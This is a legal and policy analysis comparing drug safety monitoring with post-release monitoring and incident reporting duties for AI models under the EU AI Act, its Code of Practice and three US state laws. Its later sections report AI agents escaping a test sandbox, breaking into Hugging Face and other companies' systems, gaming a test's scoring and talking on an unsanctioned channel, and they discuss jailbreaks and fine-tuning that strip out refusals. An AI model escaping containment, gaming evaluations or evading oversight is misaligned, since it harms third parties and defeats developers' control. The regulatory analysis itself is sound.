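In the meat-grinder case, *Liriano v. Hobart*, the manufacturer had learned that many customers were taking the guards off its grinders. It began adding warnings in 1962, a year after it sold the grinder at issue. New York's highest court reasoned that a manufacturer is best placed to learn how people use, modify and misuse its product. This reasoning applies well to a provider that hosts its model, but only partly to one that releases weights.

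The same court was much less willing than its German counterpart to extend the duty to other firms' products. In *Rastelli v. Goodyear* (1992), a wheel rim made by another company exploded while a man was inflating a Goodyear tyre. The court held that Goodyear did not have to warn about the dangerous rim merely because its own sound tyre could be used with it. The US Supreme Court went somewhat further in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), which concerned ship equipment that needed asbestos parts from other companies. It held that under maritime law a manufacturer must warn if its product requires a part that it knows, or has reason to know, is likely to make the whole dangerous and users probably won't realise this. German law also covers accessories that are merely in common use.

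In California, a company can even be liable for the warnings on copies of its product. In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), a woman took a generic version of an asthma drug while pregnant, about six years after Novartis had sold its rights to the brand. California's highest court allowed her children to sue Novartis over an inadequate label from before the sale. Most American courts have rejected this kind of liability, but the California court reasoned that federal law makes generic manufacturers copy the original label, so the original company controls what patients read. An AI provider doesn't control what users read about a stranger's copy of its model, because whoever publishes the copy writes its description.

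States differ on when the duty to warn after sale applies, and some courts have refused to adopt it. The duty generally has no fixed end, although some states bar claims a set number of years after the sale. It becomes harder to enforce as products change hands and the manufacturer loses track of their owners.

### Opioids and suspicious orders

Most drug monitoring is designed to detect accidental harm. Opioid painkillers are a closer precedent for AI misuse because some people deliberately defeat the drugs' protections. A long-acting tablet releases its dose slowly, but crushing it can release the whole dose at once. Manufacturers have responded with tablets that are harder to crush or dissolve.

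An opioid maker has no contact with most of the people who tamper with its tablets, so researchers collect data where the harm appears. The RADARS system, which Purdue Pharma started and Denver Health later took over, combines calls to poison centres, surveys of people entering treatment and reports from drug investigators. In 2013 the FDA required makers of long-acting opioids to study misuse, addiction, overdose and death among patients.

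This monitoring can reveal that a safeguard has made things worse. Endo reformulated its painkiller Opana ER in 2012 to make it harder to crush. Later data showed that people who abused it had largely moved from snorting to injecting, and investigators linked the injections to an outbreak of HIV in Indiana. In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the drug, and Endo complied. It was the first time the FDA had sought to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of abuse. Doctors' reports about their own patients would probably not have been enough, because many of the people injecting the drug had no prescription for it.

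US law also requires manufacturers and distributors of controlled drugs to have a system for detecting suspicious orders and to report those orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Suspicious orders include those that are unusually large, unusually frequent or very different from the customer's normal pattern. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017) that a distributor must refuse such an order unless it investigates and resolves its suspicions. The duty to monitor lasts as long as the company is registered to handle these drugs.

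A 2017 settlement with the manufacturer Mallinckrodt reached one step further down the supply chain. Mallinckrodt sold its oxycodone to distributors, which sold it to pharmacies. It paid the distributors rebates on some of those sales, and distributors had to report who had bought the pills to claim a rebate. Mallinckrodt therefore had data on customers it did not deal with directly. It paid $35 million and agreed to use the data to find and report suspicious sales to pharmacies.

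An AI provider that receives usage figures from a cloud company is in a similar position. It could notice that an unknown customer's use has risen a hundredfold in a week, even if it cannot read the prompts. This approach fails for downloadable models, because a pharmacy that sells too many pills has to order more, while someone who has downloaded a model can copy it indefinitely and never contact the provider again.

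### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

A drug report is useful partly because the product is the same for everyone. The lot number identifies a batch of nearly identical pills, and the report also gives the dose and the diagnosis. Much of this information has no exact equivalent for an AI model.

| In a drug report | Nearest equivalent for a model | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Product name and lot number | Model version, or a hash of the weights | The provider if it hosts the model, otherwise whoever runs it |
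| Dose and frequency | Prompts, settings and amount of use | The provider if it keeps the records, otherwise the user or host |
| Diagnosis | What the user was trying to do | Often only the user |
| Other medicines | Standing instructions, adapters, filters and connected tools | Usually the deployer |
| Whether the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again | Whether the same prompt produces the same result | Anyone who has the full input and the same version |

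A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name, and a downloaded model may be any of thousands of altered copies. A report that names only "Llama" identifies the model no better than "a white tablet" identifies a medicine. AI models also have no real equivalent of a dose. A single answer may help someone build a weapon, while another user may come to harm only after months of conversation.

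A model also has no prescriber. A doctor decides whether a drug suits the patient, knows the patient's history and may recognise a reaction at the next appointment. A chatbot's user usually has nobody in this role. This makes reports of harm less reliable, but they still have some value, since people also buy medicines without a prescription and the FDA accepts reports from patients. Companies and hospitals that deploy models could fill part of the doctor's role if they had a duty to report.

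The deadline for drug reports also depends on whether the FDA-approved label lists the harm. General-purpose models have no equivalent label. If providers could write their own lists of expected harms, they could list almost everything and avoid urgent reports. For example, a provider could accurately list "users may remove the safeguards", and every harm from an uncensored copy could then wait for the next periodic report. To prevent this, a regulator would have to approve the list or set the deadline by severity alone.

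Monitoring is in some ways easier for AI providers than for drug companies. A provider that hosts its model can see far more of its use than a drug company can see of a drug's. It can also safely send the same prompt to the same version a thousand times and count the harmful answers, whereas a doctor who suspects that a drug caused liver damage will hesitate to give it to the patient again. Repeating the prompt can show that the model tends to produce harmful answers, but not that one of them caused an injury.

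The hardest difference is that the person harmed by a model may not be its user. Patients generally know which drugs they took, but an elderly man who sends bail money to someone posing as his grandson has no way of knowing that a model wrote the caller's script, let alone which model. He can report the call, but he could not name the suspect product on the form. As with opioids, someone would have to look for the connection where victims turn up, such as banks, police stations and fraud helplines.

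## The duty to monitor under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, to collect data on them "actively and systematically". It requires less of companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They must keep track of serious incidents and assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act does not specify how they should monitor a model after release. A voluntary Code of Practice provides most of that detail.

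### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

Article 72, which appears in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to write a monitoring plan and gather data from deployers or other sources on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, and the effort should be proportionate to the risk.

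Suppose a company sells recruitment software that runs on another company's model, and the software starts rejecting older applicants after a model update. The software company would need enough data from employers to notice the change. The model's provider has no duty under Article 72 unless it sells a high-risk system itself.

It is not clear whether the monitoring duty in Article 72 applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws, lists the monitoring duty as applicable to systems in regulated products since 2 August 2026. Even if the database is right, providers of these systems have little to do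 for now, because the monitoring is meant to check compliance with requirements that do not apply yet.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk and has applied since August 2025. Providers must track, document and report serious incidents, and must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" from a model's development, release or use, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. A provider cannot assess the risks from use without following the model after release, but the article does not mention post-market monitoring. The Act's preamble lists such monitoring as an example of what providers should do. A preamble can guide a court's interpretation but does not create a duty by itself.

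"Keep track of" could mean filing reports as they arrive or doing something more active. The Code's preamble supports the more active reading, noting that the information leading up to an incident is often dispersed and that some of it may be lost or overwritten by the time the provider hears what happened. Providers therefore need to record relevant information before an incident occurs, which would be difficult if they deleted all their logs every day.

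### Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice

The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Under Measure 3.5, it then monitors the model to check whether the risks are still acceptable and whether the report needs an update.

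For example, a provider might justify a release on the grounds that its model refuses to help make nerve agents. If a jailbreak that reliably defeats the refusals spreads on a forum, the justification no longer holds, and the provider has to reassess the risk and update its report. If the risk is no longer acceptable, it must strengthen its safeguards and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

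This purpose also limits what a signatory has to look for. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also check for other risks, but only those that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely across the EU. Fraud like that of Alder's bail-money gang would probably not qualify, so a provider could ignore ordinary fraud and still comply with this part of the Code.

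The Measure lists eleven example methods. Five depend on what people tell the provider: user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, bug bounties and regular talks with affected groups. Public leaderboards and support for academic research bring in outside testers. A provider can also analyse its own logs in ways that protect privacy, and monitor what outsiders cannot see, such as a model's hidden reasoning.

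The other two methods are the most useful for finding altered copies. A provider can watch software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use. It can also collect information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and any resulting incidents.

Signatories can choose their monitoring methods, but the Measure requires any signatory that offers products containing its own model to monitor the model in those products. OpenAI must therefore monitor its models in ChatGPT.

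Signatories must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to its written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The last version lets evaluators measure what misuse would be possible if someone removed the model's refusals. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. A signatory can skip this process if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through it.

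### How much signatories have promised

Signatories promise "appropriate" monitoring, which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. They therefore cannot simply choose the cheapest method. A provider would have trouble calling its monitoring suitable if that monitoring could never have detected a well-known danger. The preamble adds that signatories will often have to match at least the state of the art.

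The signatory also promises to "take into account" the eleven methods. The Code does not define this phrase, which ordinarily means considering each method, with freedom to reject it for a good reason. The AI Office can ask for that reason, because signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. Since the methods are only "examples", a provider with a better method could use none of them.

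The drafters could have made all eleven methods in Measure 3.5 compulsory by requiring "appropriate monitoring, including the following methods", because the Code defines "including" as introducing a minimum.

How much freedom a provider has depends on how it releases the model. Most of the eleven methods reveal little about altered copies of an open-weight model, because the provider has no logs of their use and people who deliberately remove refusals rarely submit feedback. Searching repositories and forums is one of the few suitable methods left, and it is fairly cheap, so a provider that skipped it would need a very good justification. A provider whose model never leaves its own servers can easily justify not searching for uncensored copies, although it should still watch forums for jailbreaks.

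### Reports from others and robust safeguards

Measure 9.1 is stricter about serious incidents, which are the deaths and other grave harms that providers must report. Signatories must consider the same eleven methods, but they must also review outside sources, such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases.

Under Measure 9.1, signatories must also help downstream modifiers, users and others to report incidents by telling them about any direct channels to the provider or the authorities. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model may be the only one to learn that its version gave someone dangerous instructions, but the measure does not require that company to report it.

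Under Measure 5.1, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". The measure introduces this requirement with "including", so robustness is part of the minimum. How robust the safeguards must be depends on the risk and on how the provider distributes the model. A filter may be enough on a hosted service, but not if people can download the model.

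Refusals offer little protection in a downloadable model, since ten training examples were enough to undo them in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A provider whose open-weight model would be dangerous without refusals can't credibly claim that refusals make it safe. The provider would have to remove dangerous material from the training data or withhold the weights. The Code lists both as examples of safeguards.

Measure 5.1 covers building safeguards, but a provider also has to check whether they work. An appendix on testing requires signatories to take into account how far people "are or have been" getting around them. A provider can hardly do this without looking for jailbreaks already in circulation.

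### Jailbreaks, fine-tunes and unofficial copies

The table separates what the law requires from what signatories have promised and what the Code only suggests.

| Task | Status | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from use | Binding law (Article 55) | All providers of models with systemic risk |
| Track, document and report serious incidents | Binding law (Article 55) | All providers of models with systemic risk |
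| Monitor appropriately, including in the provider's own products | Commitment (Measure 3.5) | Signatories |
| Review outside sources for serious incidents | Commitment (Measure 9.1) | Signatories |
| Make safeguards sufficiently robust | Commitment (Measure 5.1) | Signatories |
| Search repositories, malware and forums | Example (Measure 3.5) | Signatories, who must consider it |
| Collect information on breaches of use restrictions | Example (Measure 3.5) | Signatories, who must consider it |

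No provision expressly requires a provider to search for jailbreaks. In practice, a signatory has to look for those that could lead to systemic harm, because it must monitor its own products and check whether its safeguards still work. It can ignore less serious jailbreaks, such as those that only make the model swear.

If customers fine-tune a model on the provider's own service, the provider should monitor the results, because the Code's definition of a model includes versions "fine-tuned for different purposes". The duty is weaker when the model runs on another company's cloud. The Code's preamble recognises the importance of cooperating with licensees and downstream modifiers, which may involve agreements to share information, but no Measure requires the provider to obtain the cloud company's logs.

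It is hardest to tell whether the duty covers unofficial copies. The Code's definition of a model also includes versions with few or no safeguards, and does not specify who must have made them. The drafters probably meant the provider's own internal versions. But the Code defines "use" as use by anyone, and Measure 3.5 covers information about a model's effects. The better reading is that a signatory should monitor public copies if they could change its assessment of systemic risk, even if a copy made by someone else is not legally the provider's model. Neither a court nor the AI Office has confirmed this reading.

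It is also unclear when monitoring of an open-weight model ends. The Code defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the model's "retirement" from the market. A provider can retire a hosted model by switching it off, but if it deletes an open-weight model's download page, other sites will still offer the same files. The provider could then argue that its duty has ended, although the risk would be almost unchanged.

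### Non-signatories, open weights and smaller models

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code, and names Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. Article 55 also binds Meta if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, but Meta would have to show compliance in another way. Companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information and will have to provide more detail.

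Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance either, as the Future of Life Institute points out. Breaking the Code is also not in itself a ground for a fine. To fine a signatory that ignored Measure 3.5, the Commission would have to show that the company had also broken the Act, for example by failing to assess the risks from use. That would probably not be difficult if the company had no other form of monitoring.

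Providers of open-weight models get no special treatment if the model has systemic risk. The Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from most documentation duties only if they do not have systemic risk, and Measure 3.5 has no exception for open weights.

The Act gives providers of models not classified as having systemic risk duties on documentation, copyright and training data, but doesn't require them to monitor their models or report incidents. Training the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier fine-tuning example took about a fourteenth of the compute set as the threshold for systemic risk. Unless the Commission designates that model as having systemic risk, its provider need not look for uncensored copies, even if there are hundreds.

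This gap is large because many of the uncensored models in circulation are about this size. It makes some sense for the most extreme dangers, since a small model is less likely to help anyone build a biological weapon, but much less for fraud, since a small model can already write a convincing letter.

Providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

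Few companies fall under the systemic-risk rules. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed there would be only 5 to 15. They warned that hundreds of models could cross the compute threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Model providers' duties took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and test models itself or through independent experts. It can also order a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

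The European Commission prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its formal powers if these are not enough. Christoph explains that if a provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. This could turn one of the Code's examples, such as searching model repositories, into an obligation for a particular company.

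The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the news site Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies monitor the use of their models after release and how much access they give outside evaluators. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that not every provider received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

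In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it later asked for more details, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open within weeks. Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies.

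The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. Providers could not use either defence if the Commission accused them of failing to monitor a model they had already released.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit with these powers had only 36 staff when those powers took effect. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. A unit of 36 can question companies about their monitoring, but it cannot repeat much of that monitoring itself. Uuk summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

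Insiders could help the AI Office check whether a provider monitors its models as well as it reports, because often only the provider's own staff will know whether anyone reads the alerts. The office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

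## Which incidents must be reported

The EU and three American states require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain events to an authority. In the EU, developers may have to report an event that causes a single death. The state laws require this only if the death results from tampering with a model's weights or from a loss of control. They cover most other harm only when it is on the scale of a disaster.

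### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
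- serious harm to property or the environment

The harm must already have happened. "Indirectly" covers harm that depends on a human decision. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a medicine and the user takes it and dies, the advice indirectly led to his death. The definition has no exception for jailbreaks or other misuse. A provider could still argue that its model did not lead to the harm, for example because a poisoner would have found the same instructions in a library.

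The definition refers to finished AI systems, but Article 55 requires model providers to report. The test under the Code of Practice is whether the involvement of a signatory's model directly or indirectly led to the harm. A harmful answer the model gives in another company's app can therefore be reportable.

Reportable breaches of fundamental rights are harder to identify, since almost any leak of personal data could qualify. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on serious incidents involving high-risk systems. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that the draft includes only significant, large-scale interference with these rights, such as discrimination by recruitment software. A model provider could reasonably adopt the same reading, although the draft expressly does not cover general-purpose models.

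The Act's list does not include cyberattacks, but the Code sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", including the theft of a model's weights. The Commission's guidelines for model providers also count such breaches as serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the guidelines are not binding. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definition priority where the two conflict. A signatory could therefore argue that it need not report a breach that caused none of the listed harms.

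### The EU's deadlines

The Act requires model providers to report "without undue delay". Measure 9.3 of the Code (Future of Life Institute's copy) turns this into fixed deadlines for signatories.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
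| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The signatory needs only a reasonably likely suspicion, not proof, that the model caused the harm.

Suppose a woman dies on 1 March. On 20 March the provider reads in a newspaper that she had been using a chatbot, which the article does not name. On 2 April her family's lawyer sends the provider her conversations with its model. The initial report is due within ten days, by 12 April, which is six weeks after her death. If the article had named the provider's chatbot, the ten days would arguably have started on 20 March. A provider that ignored the news would have learned of the case later, which is one reason signatories must also review outside sources.

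The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that the model was involved, the provider's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The provider also records what it does not yet know. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The provider keeps its documentation for at least five years.

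An incident is resolved once the provider has repaired the harm, if possible, and has assessed and reduced the related systemic risks. This could be difficult with open weights, because if someone uses an uncensored copy in an attack, the provider cannot repair or recall the other copies. It might have to send updates indefinitely, or persuade the AI Office that it has done all it can.

The Commission published a reporting template for these models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Its fields follow the Code's list. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the template has no obvious field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. The law firm also notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though it is unsure whether this will hold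 in practice.

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report to national authorities within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm.

### Critical safety incidents in three American states

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their AI agents escape and attack other systems, according to Fischer and Presta. California, New York and Illinois require reports of "critical safety incidents", which all three define the same way. Their laws apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

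The definition, as it appears in the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers four kinds of event:

- Someone accesses, modifies or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

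A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. Unlike the EU's definition, this one excludes harm from information that was available elsewhere in much the same form.

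The deadlines and penalties differ between the states.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or grounds for a reasonable belief | 72 hours after grounds for a reasonable belief |
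| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table's details come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois deadlines come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect in two stages. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says most provisions take effect in the first stage, and the software distributor Carahsoft confirms that these include incident reporting.

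New York's 72-hour reporting period can start before the developer has reached a conclusion. In California, a company might argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until it finishes investigating. This would matter because companies do wait. After an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI took a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that the company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its investigation to end.

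In California and New York, a report needs to give only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may add information later. The reports are exempt from public records laws, so outsiders will see only anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Both states limit the penalties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

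### Four cases of misuse and harm

The table shows how these definitions apply to four cases that a provider might face and to a real break-in by OpenAI's agents, assuming that the original model is powerful enough for the laws to apply.

| Case | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in the states? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a jailbreak, with no known harm | No | No |
| An uncensored copy gets many downloads | No | No |
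| A gang runs a fraud on a fine-tuned model | Possibly, as serious harm to property | Almost certainly not |
| A user dies after months of conversation | Yes, if the model probably contributed | Probably not |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Disputed, but probably yes for a signatory of the Code | Disputed |

Suppose a researcher posts a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, and nobody is known to have used it. The case falls outside the EU's definition, which requires harm. It also falls outside the state laws, which cover a model that deceives its developer. A signatory of the Code may have to reassess the model's risks, but it does not have to file an incident report.

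Downloads of an uncensored copy do not count as harm. If someone later uses the copy to injure a person, a state authority would have to decide whether the change to the weights was "unauthorised". A licence that lets anyone modify the model seems to authorise removing its refusals. If the licence forbids removing safeguards, the developer has a stronger reason to report.

The state laws do not explain whether an altered copy still counts as the developer's own frontier model. When New York's governor approved the original RAISE Act, she described an agreement that reports about models modified by an unaffiliated third party could state the limits of the developer's knowledge (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The amending bill does not repeat her statement, but the statement suggests that the negotiators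 did not expect modification to end the developer's duty to report.

This question will never arise for most uncensored copies in circulation, because the original models are too small. Training the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example used less than 1% of the states' compute threshold.

Suppose a gang fine-tunes a downloaded model on phone scripts and uses it to defraud 50 pensioners of €8,000 each. The Act does not define "serious harm to property", so it is unclear whether the AI Office would consider each loss or the €400,000 total. Article 3(49) is not limited to systemic risks, though the provider could object that the Code is, and that ordinary fraud is not a systemic risk. Even if the provider had no duty to search for the gang, it might have to report the fraud once the police had traced it to the model. The gang would have no duty to report, because it used far too little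 compute to become a provider.

The state laws list theft by false pretences only when a model commits it without meaningful human oversight and the damage exceeds $1 billion. They don't cover fraud by a gang that chooses its victims and makes the calls, because the gang is supervising the model.

Suppose a man talks to a chatbot about suicide for months and then kills himself. Death is on the EU's list, so the difficulty is deciding whether the model contributed to it. If the conversations show that the model discouraged him from telling his family, the provider has good reason to suspect a link and should report within ten days. If the model repeatedly urged him to call a helpline, the provider could reasonably conclude that the model did not contribute, a judgement that drug companies are not allowed to make about most adverse events.

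The state laws probably do not cover his death. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and a chatbot that gives terrible advice in an ordinary conversation is not out of control in the usual sense. The laws do not define "loss of control". If the term included any behaviour the developer did not intend, his death would count, but so would an injury from almost any serious mistake.

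### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests, and it ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online and then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

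On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded after an investigation in August that the agents seemed more focused on how OpenAI scored it.

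Arnold and Llerena examine all three laws because the states share a definition, although only California's was in force at the time. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the incident could qualify only as a model deceiving its developer. Arnold and Llerena doubt that it clearly meets all three conditions for that category.

The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen information. Or they may have used every available means to solve the task without hiding anything. METR found that the agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, which strengthens the case for deception, though they could have got round a rule without deceiving the people who made it. The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skills inside a sandbox, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

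Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. They argue that most improvements in AI make models more dangerous in some way, and that this incident was far from causing mass injury. However, the definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions models that carry out cyberattacks without human oversight or evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. The harm fell short only in scale, and a rule about increased risk should not require large harm to have happened already. The case for a duty to report is therefore somewhat stronger than they suggest, though OpenAI could still have disputed whether there was deception.

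They also object that a developer may not be able to tell whether a model was deceptive until someone has investigated. The law therefore requires a report only from a company that already has the information the report is supposed to produce.

OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta doubt that even this one was reportable, since it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property.

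OpenAI has signed the Code, so it has a weaker case for not reporting than a company bound only by the Act. An attack on another company's servers fits the Code's description of a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories promise to report within five days. It would be inconsistent for OpenAI to make that promise and then claim that cyberattacks are not serious incidents. OpenAI also may not have been exempt from reporting just because one of the models was unreleased. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases, and signatories of the Code promise to report incidents throughout a model's lifecycle.

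The next escape could easily fall outside the reporting rules. If an agent gets out of its sandbox but engineers stop it before it reaches anyone's computers, nothing on the EU's list has happened, even though the failure of control would be the same as in July.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta. Uuk reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. The reporting system is not working well if the Commission has to ask for the number of incidents.

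Google disclosed a similar incident in September, nearly two months after it happened, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. A Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed credentials it believed were within the scope of the test. If so, it is hard to argue that the model deceived Google. According to Fischer and Presta, no such escape had clearly met the states' definition by the end of November.

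### Too few reports or too many

With a reporting threshold as high as the states', the authorities will mostly learn of disasters that are already in the news and will miss the smaller failures, reports of which might have helped someone prevent those disasters.

A very low reporting threshold would give regulators more reports than they could read. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. If it had to report each ban, it would send about 63,000 reports a day. The 36 people in the AI Office's unit would each have to read about 1,750 a day from this one company, and a report about someone planning an attack could go unread for months.

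Arnold and Llerena would lower the states' threshold and choose incidents by how much the government or the public would learn from a report. They suggest including events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. The theft of a model or a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. They think companies could manage this because the state reports are so short. They would keep the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. Once regulators understood a type of event well, companies could stop reporting it.

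This would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but "unexpected" is a vague test. A company that expects its agents to misbehave could claim that nothing they did was unexpected. A regulator would have to publish examples and revise them often, which is why Arnold and Llerena want it to have the power to make rules. New York's new office has that power and can consider additional reporting requirements. In California, a state department must recommend updates to several definitions every year, but not to the definition of "critical safety incident".

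### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories have to tell the AI Office about near misses only if a serious incident does happen and their monitoring has found a pattern that is probably connected to it. Even then, they can leave the near misses out of the initial report. For example, a provider whose agents escape from a sandbox five times without doing damage does not have to file an incident report until a later escape harms somebody.

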